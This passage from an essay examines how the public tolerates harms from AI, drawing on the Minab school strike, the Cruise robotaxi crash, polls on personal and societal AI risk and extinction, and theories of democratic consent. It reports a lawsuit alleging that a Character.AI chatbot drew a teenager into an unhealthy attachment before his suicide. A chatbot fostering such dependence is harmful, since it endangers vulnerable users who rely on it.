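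Kraitzman and colleagues avoided highly graphic pictures, so their results cannot show how people react to those. The political scientists Scott Gartner and Christopher Gelpi have argued that "information matters—not presentation style", but Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, expects pictures to matter more than words. He and his co-authors designed an experiment that varies whether Americans see the targets of drone strikes dehumanised in words or in pictures, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. They planned to repeat it in Israel. A conference abstract, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), describes the research as the first experimental test of its kind, but neither text reports results.

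In two earlier studies by Lushenko and co-authors, support for drone strikes was highest among people who read nothing about the target's skin colour, location, gender role or sex. Lushenko suggests that knowing more about targets humanises them. If so, the public might accept a strike most readily when it knows least about who died. However, the studies described the intended targets, and people may react differently to bystanders.

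The Abu Ghraib photographs are the best-known case in which pictures seem to have changed opinion about a war. According to Inkstick, scholars have called the fall in approval after CBS broadcast them in April 2004 one of the sharpest in wartime for half a century. The US military had announced an investigation into the abuse of detainees that January, but its short statement had no pictures and attracted little attention. This makes it plausible that the photographs mattered, but the evidence is observational. No comparable group of Americans lived through the same weeks without seeing them, and April was also the deadliest month of the war up to then for US troops. Even if the photographs caused the whole fall, a picture of a bombed house might not have the same effect, because they showed deliberate cruelty, which people tend to judge more harshly than accidental harm.

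### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths. Other counts range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

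The public learned about the deaths long before it learned how they had happened. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that US officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with a stake in the story, but it attributes the claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. The inquiry began in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review.

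Suspicion that AI had played a part arose early. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), published on 24 March, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In September, almost seven months after the strike, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Journalists and their sources, rather than the Pentagon, made the suspected causes public.

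How much AI contributed is still in dispute. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article lists AI as one of several causes. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that a targeting system called Maven had recommended the school site. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg and Petraeus could both be right, since an officer can approve a target that software has proposed. Old images could also have misled the officer or the software.

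US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The order of events does not show whether these changes came from the military's own inquiry, the press coverage or the wish not to repeat a terrible mistake.

No published poll appears to have asked Americans the same question about AI targeting before and after people learned of its possible role in Minab. Jungherr and colleagues' survey ended just after the strike and could serve as a baseline. Until someone repeats its question about air strike targets, we won't know whether Minab changed Americans' answers. Support for the Gulf War held after the Amiriyah bombing, which is a reason not to assume that Minab changed them.

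### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's early public account covered the collision but not the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the dragging public 22 days after the crash, when it suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant to show the full video, but a poor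 internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Staff also had not told the officials about the dragging.

Within weeks, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country and recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in the same city. The reaction to Cruise was strong even though only one woman was injured and most news reports did not name her. But the DMV objected to both the danger and the missing footage, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if Cruise had pointed out the dragging on the first day.

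The motoring organisation AAA surveys American drivers about self-driving cars each year, which allows a crude comparison of attitudes before and after the Cruise crash. In early 2023, 68% said they were afraid of the cars, and in early 2024, three months after the crash became national news, 66% did. The difference is well within sampling error. Fear had risen sharply from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, but the crash cannot explain that increase because it happened later. The survey may have missed a stronger reaction in San Francisco, but it gives no sign that one highly publicised injury made the country less tolerant of the technology.

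### A teenager's death and the law on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Few people outside his family connected the death with AI until October, eight months later, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and told the story to the New York Times. Garcia argued that the chatbot had drawn her son into an unhealthy attachment and had failed to protect him. The company contested the lawsuit.

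A year later, in October 2025, California passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The following month, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

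Garcia campaigned for this law, and State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it, cited her son's case. The case was therefore part of the debate, but the bill might have passed without it. Other families had sued by then, including one that blamed ChatGPT for their son's death, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. No poll seems to have measured opinion on such chatbots just before and after Garcia's lawsuit, so it is unclear whether legislators followed public opinion or acted ahead of it.

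Harm is much harder to count in this case than in the other two. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed, helped or did not affect.

### A slightly higher accident rate

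Some harms have no identifiable victim, even in principle. In a hypothetical example, a fleet of self-driving cars covers 10 billion miles a year and has one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or 100 a year. A software update then makes the ride smoother but raises the crash rate by 5%. The update causes five more fatal crashes a year, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 100. A bereaved family could say only that there was a 5 in 105 chance, or just under 5%, that the update was responsible.

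A reporter could cover every one of these crashes without revealing the harm. Counting would reveal it eventually, but not soon. By chance alone, the annual number of crashes would typically vary by about 10 (the square root of 100), which is twice the effect of the update. Over T years, the update adds 5T crashes, while chance variation grows only to 10√T. The increase becomes statistically significant when

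5T > 1.96 × 10√T

which takes a little over 15 years. By then, the update would have caused about 77 fatal crashes. A company with detailed data on near misses could notice the problem much sooner, but the public could not.

People saved by a technology are just as hard to see. If an update cut fatal crashes from 100 to 80, reporters could still interview 80 bereaved families, but nobody could identify the people the update had saved. Jenni and Loewenstein describe the same imbalance in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, where opponents could name workers who would lose their jobs, but supporters could not name the people who would get the jobs it would create.

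The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Jenni and Loewenstein quote, wrote in 1968 that people would flood the post office with money for a six-year-old who needed an operation, but few would shed a tear if worse hospitals caused "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths". The replications cast doubt on his claim about the child, at least as a general rule about donations, but they do not show that people care about the hospital deaths. In the experiment with the little girl, Small and colleagues also told some donors about the identifiable victim effect before asking for money. Gifts to the girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to statistics hardly changed, from $1.17 to $1.26.

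If the share of an at-risk group that is harmed matters as much as Jenni and Loewenstein found, how people describe the five extra crashes will affect how serious they seem. Five more sounds negligible among the tens of thousands of road deaths in the United States, but worse on top of 100 in one company's cars. If all five happened at the same junction, the city would probably close it.

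## AI polls: harm to oneself, to society and to humanity

Pollsters who ask about AI in general seldom describe a particular accident or victim. They ask about harm to the respondent, to society or to humanity as a whole. Most of these questions measure worry or expected harm, not tolerance. Someone can expect AI to do a lot of damage and still accept it for its benefits.

### Whom the questions name

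Four national polls from autumn 2026 give a good picture of American opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in September, 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), had the most detailed questions about different kinds of harm.

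The table also includes some questions from an earlier release with almost the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults for that poll in March.

| Who might be harmed | Subject of the question | Poll (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent | Whether AI is good or bad for them personally | ABC News, October | 49% bad, 50% good |
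| The respondent | Whether AI may make their own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 30% of employed people concerned |
| Workers in general | Number of job opportunities for people | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 70% expect a decrease |
| US workers | Importance of government protection | Ortutay and Sanders, September | About 8 in 10 say extremely or very important |
| Children and students | Effect of AI on education | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 64% expect more harm than good |
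| Neighbours of a data centre | Building one in the respondent's community | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 65% oppose, 24% support |
| Society | Whether AI is good or bad for society | ABC News, October | 57% bad, 42% good |
| Humanity | Possible threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% concerned |
| Humanity | Risk of human extinction | ABC News, October | 33% see a high risk |

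Education is only a rough stand-in for children, because it also covers universities and adult learners.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be very concerned without calling the risk high, so the two results on humanity need not conflict. In a third poll, of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Quinnipiac's 73% therefore shows that most people take the possibility seriously, but not that most people expect it to happen.

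### Harm to me and harm to everyone else

Comparing answers from different polls can get the relationship between personal and societal harm backwards. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years. A month later, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. These figures suggest that Americans fear more for themselves than for society, but Pew's respondents could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 44% did, while only 11% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion.

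When the same people judged harm to themselves and harm to society in the same format, they expected society to do worse. The largest gap was in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Answer | For society | For the respondent | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | AI will be mostly or very risky | 48.6% | 24.1% | 24.5 |
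| Pew Research Center | Negative impact over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| ABC News | AI is bad | 57% | 49% | 8 |

In the ABC poll, the gap was about the same for Democrats (63% and 55%) as for independents (58% and 49%). Questions about benefits also show a gap. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but 37% called it good for society.

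The difference is even larger for jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete. So at least 41% of workers expected fewer jobs but weren't concerned about their own. Both views have become more common since April 2025, when 56% of adults expected fewer jobs and 21% of workers were concerned about their own.

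### Why personal risk looks smaller

Eom and colleagues also asked how risky AI would be for "the average American", and 34.7% answered mostly or very risky. This splits the 24.5-point gap between society and the respondent into two parts:

48.6 − 24.1 = (48.6 − 34.7) + (34.7 − 24.1) = 13.9 + 10.6

Neither question was about the respondent, so how people see themselves can't explain the 13.9-point difference. Society can suffer harms that most individuals hardly notice, such as less trustworthy news or a more unequal economy. In the ABC poll, 54% saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, and people with high and low incomes were about equally likely to say so.

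The other 10.6 points look more like optimism about oneself. The respondents represent the adult population, so if they had all judged correctly, their personal risks would on average match the risk to the average American. But scored from 1 (not at all risky) to 5 (very risky), the answers averaged 2.81 for "you personally" and 3.21 for "the average American". Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor who worked on the university's polls, sees the same tendency in the answers about jobs and thinks people find it easier to predict a worse labour market than to imagine losing out themselves.

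But some people who see more risk to society than to themselves may be right. Suppose AI is about to eliminate ten jobs in a company of 100 employees, and everyone knows which ten. All 100 can call this a serious loss for the workforce, while 90 of them correctly say that their own jobs are safe. So when the harm will fall on a few people, a gap between perceived personal and societal risk doesn't prove wishful thinking.

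People may also know less about the dangers to themselves. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of image generators in which participants knew that the technology could displace workers but were "oblivious" to personal risks such as being sued for copyright infringement. News stories about AI mostly describe its effects on other people, while users may know it from their own experience as a program that helps with their emails.

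In Eom and colleagues' survey, about as many people thought AI would be mostly or very beneficial for themselves (25.3%) as for society (25.5%). AI seeming remote from people's lives therefore doesn't seem to explain, on its own, why they expect less personal harm, because it should also lead them to expect fewer personal benefits.

The gap matters for tolerance because a purely selfish public would care little about limiting a technology that mainly threatened others. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their own daily lives, but 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 14% did not support the requirement, so at least 20% of adults supported it despite expecting to benefit personally. They may have been thinking of other people, or of a catastrophe that would end their own benefits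 too.

### Data centres in general and data centres nearby

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, pose some of the few AI risks that are tied to a particular place. Their neighbours may face noise, pressure on the water supply and higher electricity bills, while people all over the world use the models. If Americans only wanted someone else to bear these harms, we would expect them to support data centres in general but oppose them nearby.

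Polls have found that Americans object more to data centres in their own community, but also view them negatively for the country as a whole. According to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), 51% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good. Local opposition was about 14 points higher than national disapproval. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed local ones.

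A June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people seems to show the reverse. Volcovici and Lange report that 64% disagreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing, while 57% would oppose one in their community. However, some of the 64% may have objected to the speed rather than the buildings. Support fits the usual pattern better, since 33% favoured rapid construction but only 14% were okay with a data centre near them.

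Local opposition is remarkably consistent across polls:

| Poll | Oppose a local data centre | Support one |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 65% | 24% |
| Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* | About 70% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) | 61% | – |
| UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) | 65% | 11% |
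| University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* | 65% | Under 20% |

Support varies more than opposition across polls, probably partly because the polls offer different answer options. About a quarter of UMass Poll's 1,000 respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data centre. People with no strong view may choose a middle option if there is one and say yes otherwise.

Opinion about data centres can also change while opinion about AI stays the same. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 citizens in June and July 2026, local opposition to data centres had risen by 12 points in four months, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years stayed at 39%. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a similar shift in Pew's polling since January, although many people were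 still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

Researchers disagree about what bothers a data centre's neighbours most. Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a Harvard poll in which expected effects on community life mattered more than power bills. Quinnipiac's list did not include community life, and people who already dislike a project will readily agree with several objections to it. Opponents in the UMass poll also mentioned disruption and a general distrust of AI and its makers.

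Money still seems to reduce opposition. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres weakened when AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing damage to the local environment. Compensation is one of the things people can mean by consent, and it is much easier to arrange for the neighbours of a data centre than for pedestrians in a robotaxi's path. But the companies would have to keep their promises, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

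### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, an article in Neuroscience News, summarises three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

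Warnings about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Throughout, they were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Similarly, 65% of respondents in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's victims. It is weaker evidence about politics, where one risk could still displace another even if people worry about both, because legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Researchers could test this by asking participants to divide a fixed budget between preventing present harms and preventing catastrophes.

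The experiments also can't show that people care more about today's victims than about humanity as a whole. Immediate harms are nearer in time, more certain and more familiar, and any of these differences could explain why people are more concerned about them.

### Which algorithm should be banned?

Opinion polls usually cover one kind of harm at a time, so they can't show how people weigh harm to themselves against benefits to others. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, used a conjoint experiment to find out. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India each saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied at random on seven features.

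These are some of the AMCEs, in percentage points. A positive number means that the feature made people more likely to ban the algorithm.

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that respondents and people like them lose their jobs | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| New jobs for society | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | No clear effect | +9 | +8 |
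| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

India's figure for job losses is for a "somewhat high" risk. China's +9 and India's −7 for new jobs are significant only at the 10% level.

The threat to respondents' own jobs and the promise of new jobs for others almost cancel out. In Germany, an algorithm with both features would be only about 2 points more likely to be banned than one with neither, and in Britain it would be 3 points less likely. We would expect people who put themselves first to give their own jobs far more weight. But the threatened group included "people like" the respondent, so some of the 15-point increase may reflect concern for colleagues. Respondents may also have hoped to get one of the new jobs.

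In Germany and Britain, consent to the use of personal data had a larger effect than personal job risk. Consent to data use is very different from consent to physical danger, but the result shows that people object when AI companies take something without asking. Discrimination typically harms minorities, so many of the Germans and Britons who wanted to ban discriminatory algorithms were probably not thinking of themselves as the victims.

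Economic benefits did not make up for bad conduct. Ehret used the results to predict how people would judge an algorithm that discriminated, took data without consent, chose between people and money and was impossible to understand. Germans would be more likely than average to ban it, even if it created jobs and put none at risk. They would be less likely than average to ban an algorithm that behaved well but caused net job losses.

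The survey averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, so the differences between countries are uncertain. All respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the Indian sample was mostly male, urban and well educated. Most people in 2019 had never used an AI chatbot. Because the survey used forced choices, the results show only relative tolerance.

### When a machine settles a dispute with the landlord

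*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent German survey, in which 488 people read about a tenant and a landlord who both consult an AI about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks in each of its roles.

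The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, both just above the midpoint. The European Union's AI Act classes mediation by AI as high-risk but not legal advice to citizens, so these Germans did not make the same distinction as the law, at least in a tenancy dispute. Consent didn't seem to matter much either, even though people choose whether to ask a chatbot for advice and have less control over what happens in court. However, everyone rated both uses after reading the same story, which may have made the two scores more alike.

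People who considered AI fair were more accepting. Each extra point on the five-point fairness scale went with 0.27 points more acceptance for advice and 0.31 for mediation. Respondents who had often experienced discrimination were not clearly less accepting than others, though they might have had more to fear from a biased system. Some may have hoped that a machine would treat them better than people had.

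In their own words, respondents worried most about AI errors. For mediation, the next most common concern was the lack of a human element, such as empathy. They saw saving time as the main benefit of mediation and help with procedures as the main benefit of advice. Kieslich and colleagues asked about risks to individuals, organisations, particular groups and society together, so the ratings can't show whether people were thinking of themselves or of others.

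### When everyone is among the victims

When the risk is extinction, researchers can't make most of the comparisons they use to study tolerance, because every respondent would be among the victims. Someone who cares only about their own survival and someone who cares equally about all eight billion people both have a strong reason to oppose the risk, so researchers can't tell from opposition alone which view a respondent holds.

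Nobody can opt out of the risk of a global catastrophe, whereas a nervous passenger can avoid robotaxis and residents can sometimes move away from a data centre. A referendum wouldn't solve this problem, because the losing side would still face the risk, as would people in countries that held no vote.

Even so, people don't all have the same amount to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advanced AI would halve everyone's yearly risk of death for ten years but might kill everyone at the start. A person with a 4% yearly risk now has a 66% chance of surviving the decade, which the AI would raise to 82%. If q is the chance that the AI kills everyone, a purely selfish person would accept the gamble as long as

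(1 − q) × 0.82 > 0.66

which allows a q of up to about 19%. A young adult with a yearly risk of 0.1% would accept only about 0.5%. An older person's selfish choice could therefore expose the young to nearly 40 times as much risk as they would accept for themselves.

Younger Americans are more negative about AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 thought it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But they also have other reasons to be negative, such as their job prospects. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z, its youngest group, expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

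None of the questions described so far measures what chance of extinction people would accept. The closest is a question in Quinnipiac's September poll about what AI companies in the United States should do. Given four options, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, a finding also highlighted in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). These answers show that most people want more caution, but not whether someone who wants an evaluation would afterwards accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or one in a hundred, or would say that a company may not impose any such risk.

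Pollsters could learn more by telling different groups of respondents that the chance of extinction is one in ten, one in a thousand or one in a million, while keeping the benefits the same. They could then ask each group whether the government should let the company go ahead. If approval hardly differed between groups, people would be reacting to the idea of extinction rather than to its probability. Pollsters could also ask whether the company would need permission from other countries.

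Voters who don't treat AI as a political priority don't necessarily tolerate its risks. According to Jain's headline, a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". These are the 25% who thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their two most important issues. But voters could choose only two issues, and many may have picked problems they thought politicians could solve. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried about both his job and killer robots but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

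### Questions about nationality, consent and visibility

The major AI polls do not appear to have asked Americans how they would feel if the same AI system harmed foreigners instead of other Americans. AP-NORC asked how important it was to protect workers in the United States, but not whether it mattered if AI eliminated jobs in India. The other country these polls mention is China, but as a competitor, not as a place where AI might hurt people. Quinnipiac asked in March about the military using AI to select targets, which 51% opposed, but the question did not mention who might be near those targets.

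Pollsters also leave out consent. They ask whether people want a data centre in their community, but apparently not whether they would accept one that their neighbours had approved in a vote but they themselves had not. They also don't ask whether companies should be allowed to test powerful systems on a public that never agreed to take part. Ehret's experiment varied consent, but only consent to data collection.

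People who say that AI is bad for society may be picturing a teenager they read about, an unemployment figure or a film. To test whether the victim's visibility affects people's answers, a pollster could tell half the sample about a chatbot that contributed to the death of one named user and the other half about a chatbot that raised the number of suicides by one, then ask everyone whether the company should be allowed to keep offering it.

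## What democratic oversight should take from public tolerance

Governments can use evidence about public tolerance to predict what voters will let them do, but the evidence can't settle what they should do, because that depends on whose opinion ought to count. If most Americans would accept an AI targeting system that saves some of their soldiers but kills more Afghan villagers, a president can infer that using it carries little political risk. People would still disagree about whether to use it. Some would follow the majority, others would give a say to everyone exposed to the risk, and still others think that some protections should hold whatever the public tolerates.

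### Following the majority

On the simplest view, an elected government should use risky AI where most voters accept it and hold back where they don't. Voters can dismiss a government that gets this wrong, unlike a company's safety team or a panel of philosophers. Voters also bear some of the harm. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will think hard before starting one.

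Surveys give this view some support. Americans in the Esor survey gave foreign civilian deaths a lot of weight, and a large majority in a Quinnipiac poll said that AI companies should meet independent safety standards. A government that followed these opinions would be more careful than one that ignored them.

Voters can judge only what they know about, so a duty to report is a good way to put this view into practice. Section 1057 of the US defence act for 2018, reprinted in the Department of Defense's report on that year, requires the defence secretary to report to Congress every year on civilians killed or injured in American operations. The secretary must also release a public version at the same time, unless he or she certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide* lists what Congress has added since. For example,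 the defence act for 2023 called for separate figures for men, women and children, and for information on whether investigators had interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

Congress can also withhold money to enforce its demands. In 2018 it told the Pentagon to put an official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. Three years later there was still no policy, and Congress withheld a quarter of the operating funds for the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon released one. The department issued its instruction on civilian harm in December 2023, more than five years after the original request.

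This restraint weakens when the victims can't vote. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI targeting system would save 60 of a country's soldiers and kill 100 more foreign civilians than the old method. Voters give a foreign civilian's death half the weight of a soldier's, and they hear about only half of the civilian deaths. To them, the cost looks like

100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25

which is well below 60, so they approve. If the government published every death, the cost would rise to 50, and they would still approve. They would object only if they also gave a foreign civilian's death more than 0.6 times the weight of a soldier's, which would raise the cost above 60. Casualty reports can correct for deaths that voters don't see, but not for deaths that voters see and discount. *Weighing Lives in War* suggests that many Americans do discount them.

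Defenders of majority rule can reply that voters sometimes act for people who have no vote. In 1792 the British Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures. The enslaved had no say in Parliament, and most of the signers couldn't vote either. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Majority opinion can therefore protect outsiders, but in this case it took a long campaign.

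Recent American experience is less encouraging. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the military's programme to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The order of events doesn't prove that the cuts caused the deaths. Political pressure came too late for the people who died, but it may still have some effect, as Rose and Allam add that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

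A law passed by a majority can also lose much of its force without anyone repealing it. Congress required the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The *2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026) states that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) kept the centre operating throughout the fiscal year. But a department can meet such a requirement while cutting the wider programme, as Rose and Allam describe.

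### A say for the people exposed

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) examines the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. People usually justify democracy by saying that those who must live with a decision should help to make it. On that reasoning, it seems arbitrary to exclude people abroad who must live with it too. A Yemeni dock worker has far more at stake in an American decision to bomb the port than a voter in Nebraska.

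Hansson starts from individual rights instead. If people have a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, whoever exposes them owes them a justification. It isn't enough that other people benefit or that a majority approves.

Goodin shows that it is hard to say whom a decision will affect before it is made. The dock workers have a claim to take part if the United States decides to bomb the port, but if it decides not to, their lives may stay as they were. Who should vote would then depend on the result of the vote. Goodin argues that to avoid this circle, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Taken literally, that gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

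Being affected by a choice doesn't always give someone a right to help make it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The analogy is weaker for physical danger, because a pedestrian has a right not to be run over, whereas the suitors had no right to marry her.

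Critics also worry that if a robotaxi company needed the agreement of everyone it put at risk, one pedestrian could veto all its cars, even if they made the streets safer. Hansson tries to prevent this by making an exception for fair systems of risk-taking that benefit the exposed person. But someone still has to decide whether a system is fair, and people will disagree about that too.

The most practical reply is that a say can be less than a veto. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. A cruder version would give a hearing to anyone whose yearly risk of death from a project exceeds one in a million. If officials expect robotaxis to kill two pedestrians a year in a city of 800,000, the average resident's risk is 2.5 in a million, which earns a hearing. Someone who visits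 for 20 days a year has a risk of

2.5 × 20 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.14 in a million

and doesn't get one. The threshold is arbitrary in the same way as a voting age, but it gives the principle a clear boundary.

A treaty already does something similar for large industrial projects. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project such as a nuclear plant must notify any other country the project might seriously harm. It must let the public there comment on the same terms as its own public and take those comments into account, but it still makes the final decision. In 2016 the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain had broken these rules over the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Britain had not notified countries a major accident might affect, on the grounds that serious harm abroad was unlikely. The convention can therefore entitle people abroad to comment even when a catastrophe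 is improbable, which makes it an interesting model for frontier AI.

Public hearings are a poor model for air strikes because an air force can't hold one in a village it is about to attack. Goodin's alternatives to a worldwide vote are more useful here, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders and making it compensate those it harms.

### Protections that don't depend on opinion

In the Iran experiment, majorities of Americans were willing to bomb a city to spare American soldiers. A ban on attacking civilians would not protect the people in that city if it lapsed whenever most voters wanted it to. Such cases are the best argument for protections that hold regardless of what the public tolerates. The law of war is the oldest large-scale example, and Germany has tried something similar for self-driving cars.

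In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission, whose chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former constitutional judge. It published 20 rules for automated driving the next year. Parliament passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, and a decree with technical details followed in 2022. Some of the commission's rules became law and others didn't:

| The commission's rule (2017) | What became of it |
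|---|---|
| Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property | In the 2021 act |
| In an unavoidable accident, cars may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | In the 2021 act, which forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics |
| Nobody may offset victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Not in the act |
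| Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved | Partly in the 2022 decree, which forbids ranking the safety of people outside the car below that of its occupants |

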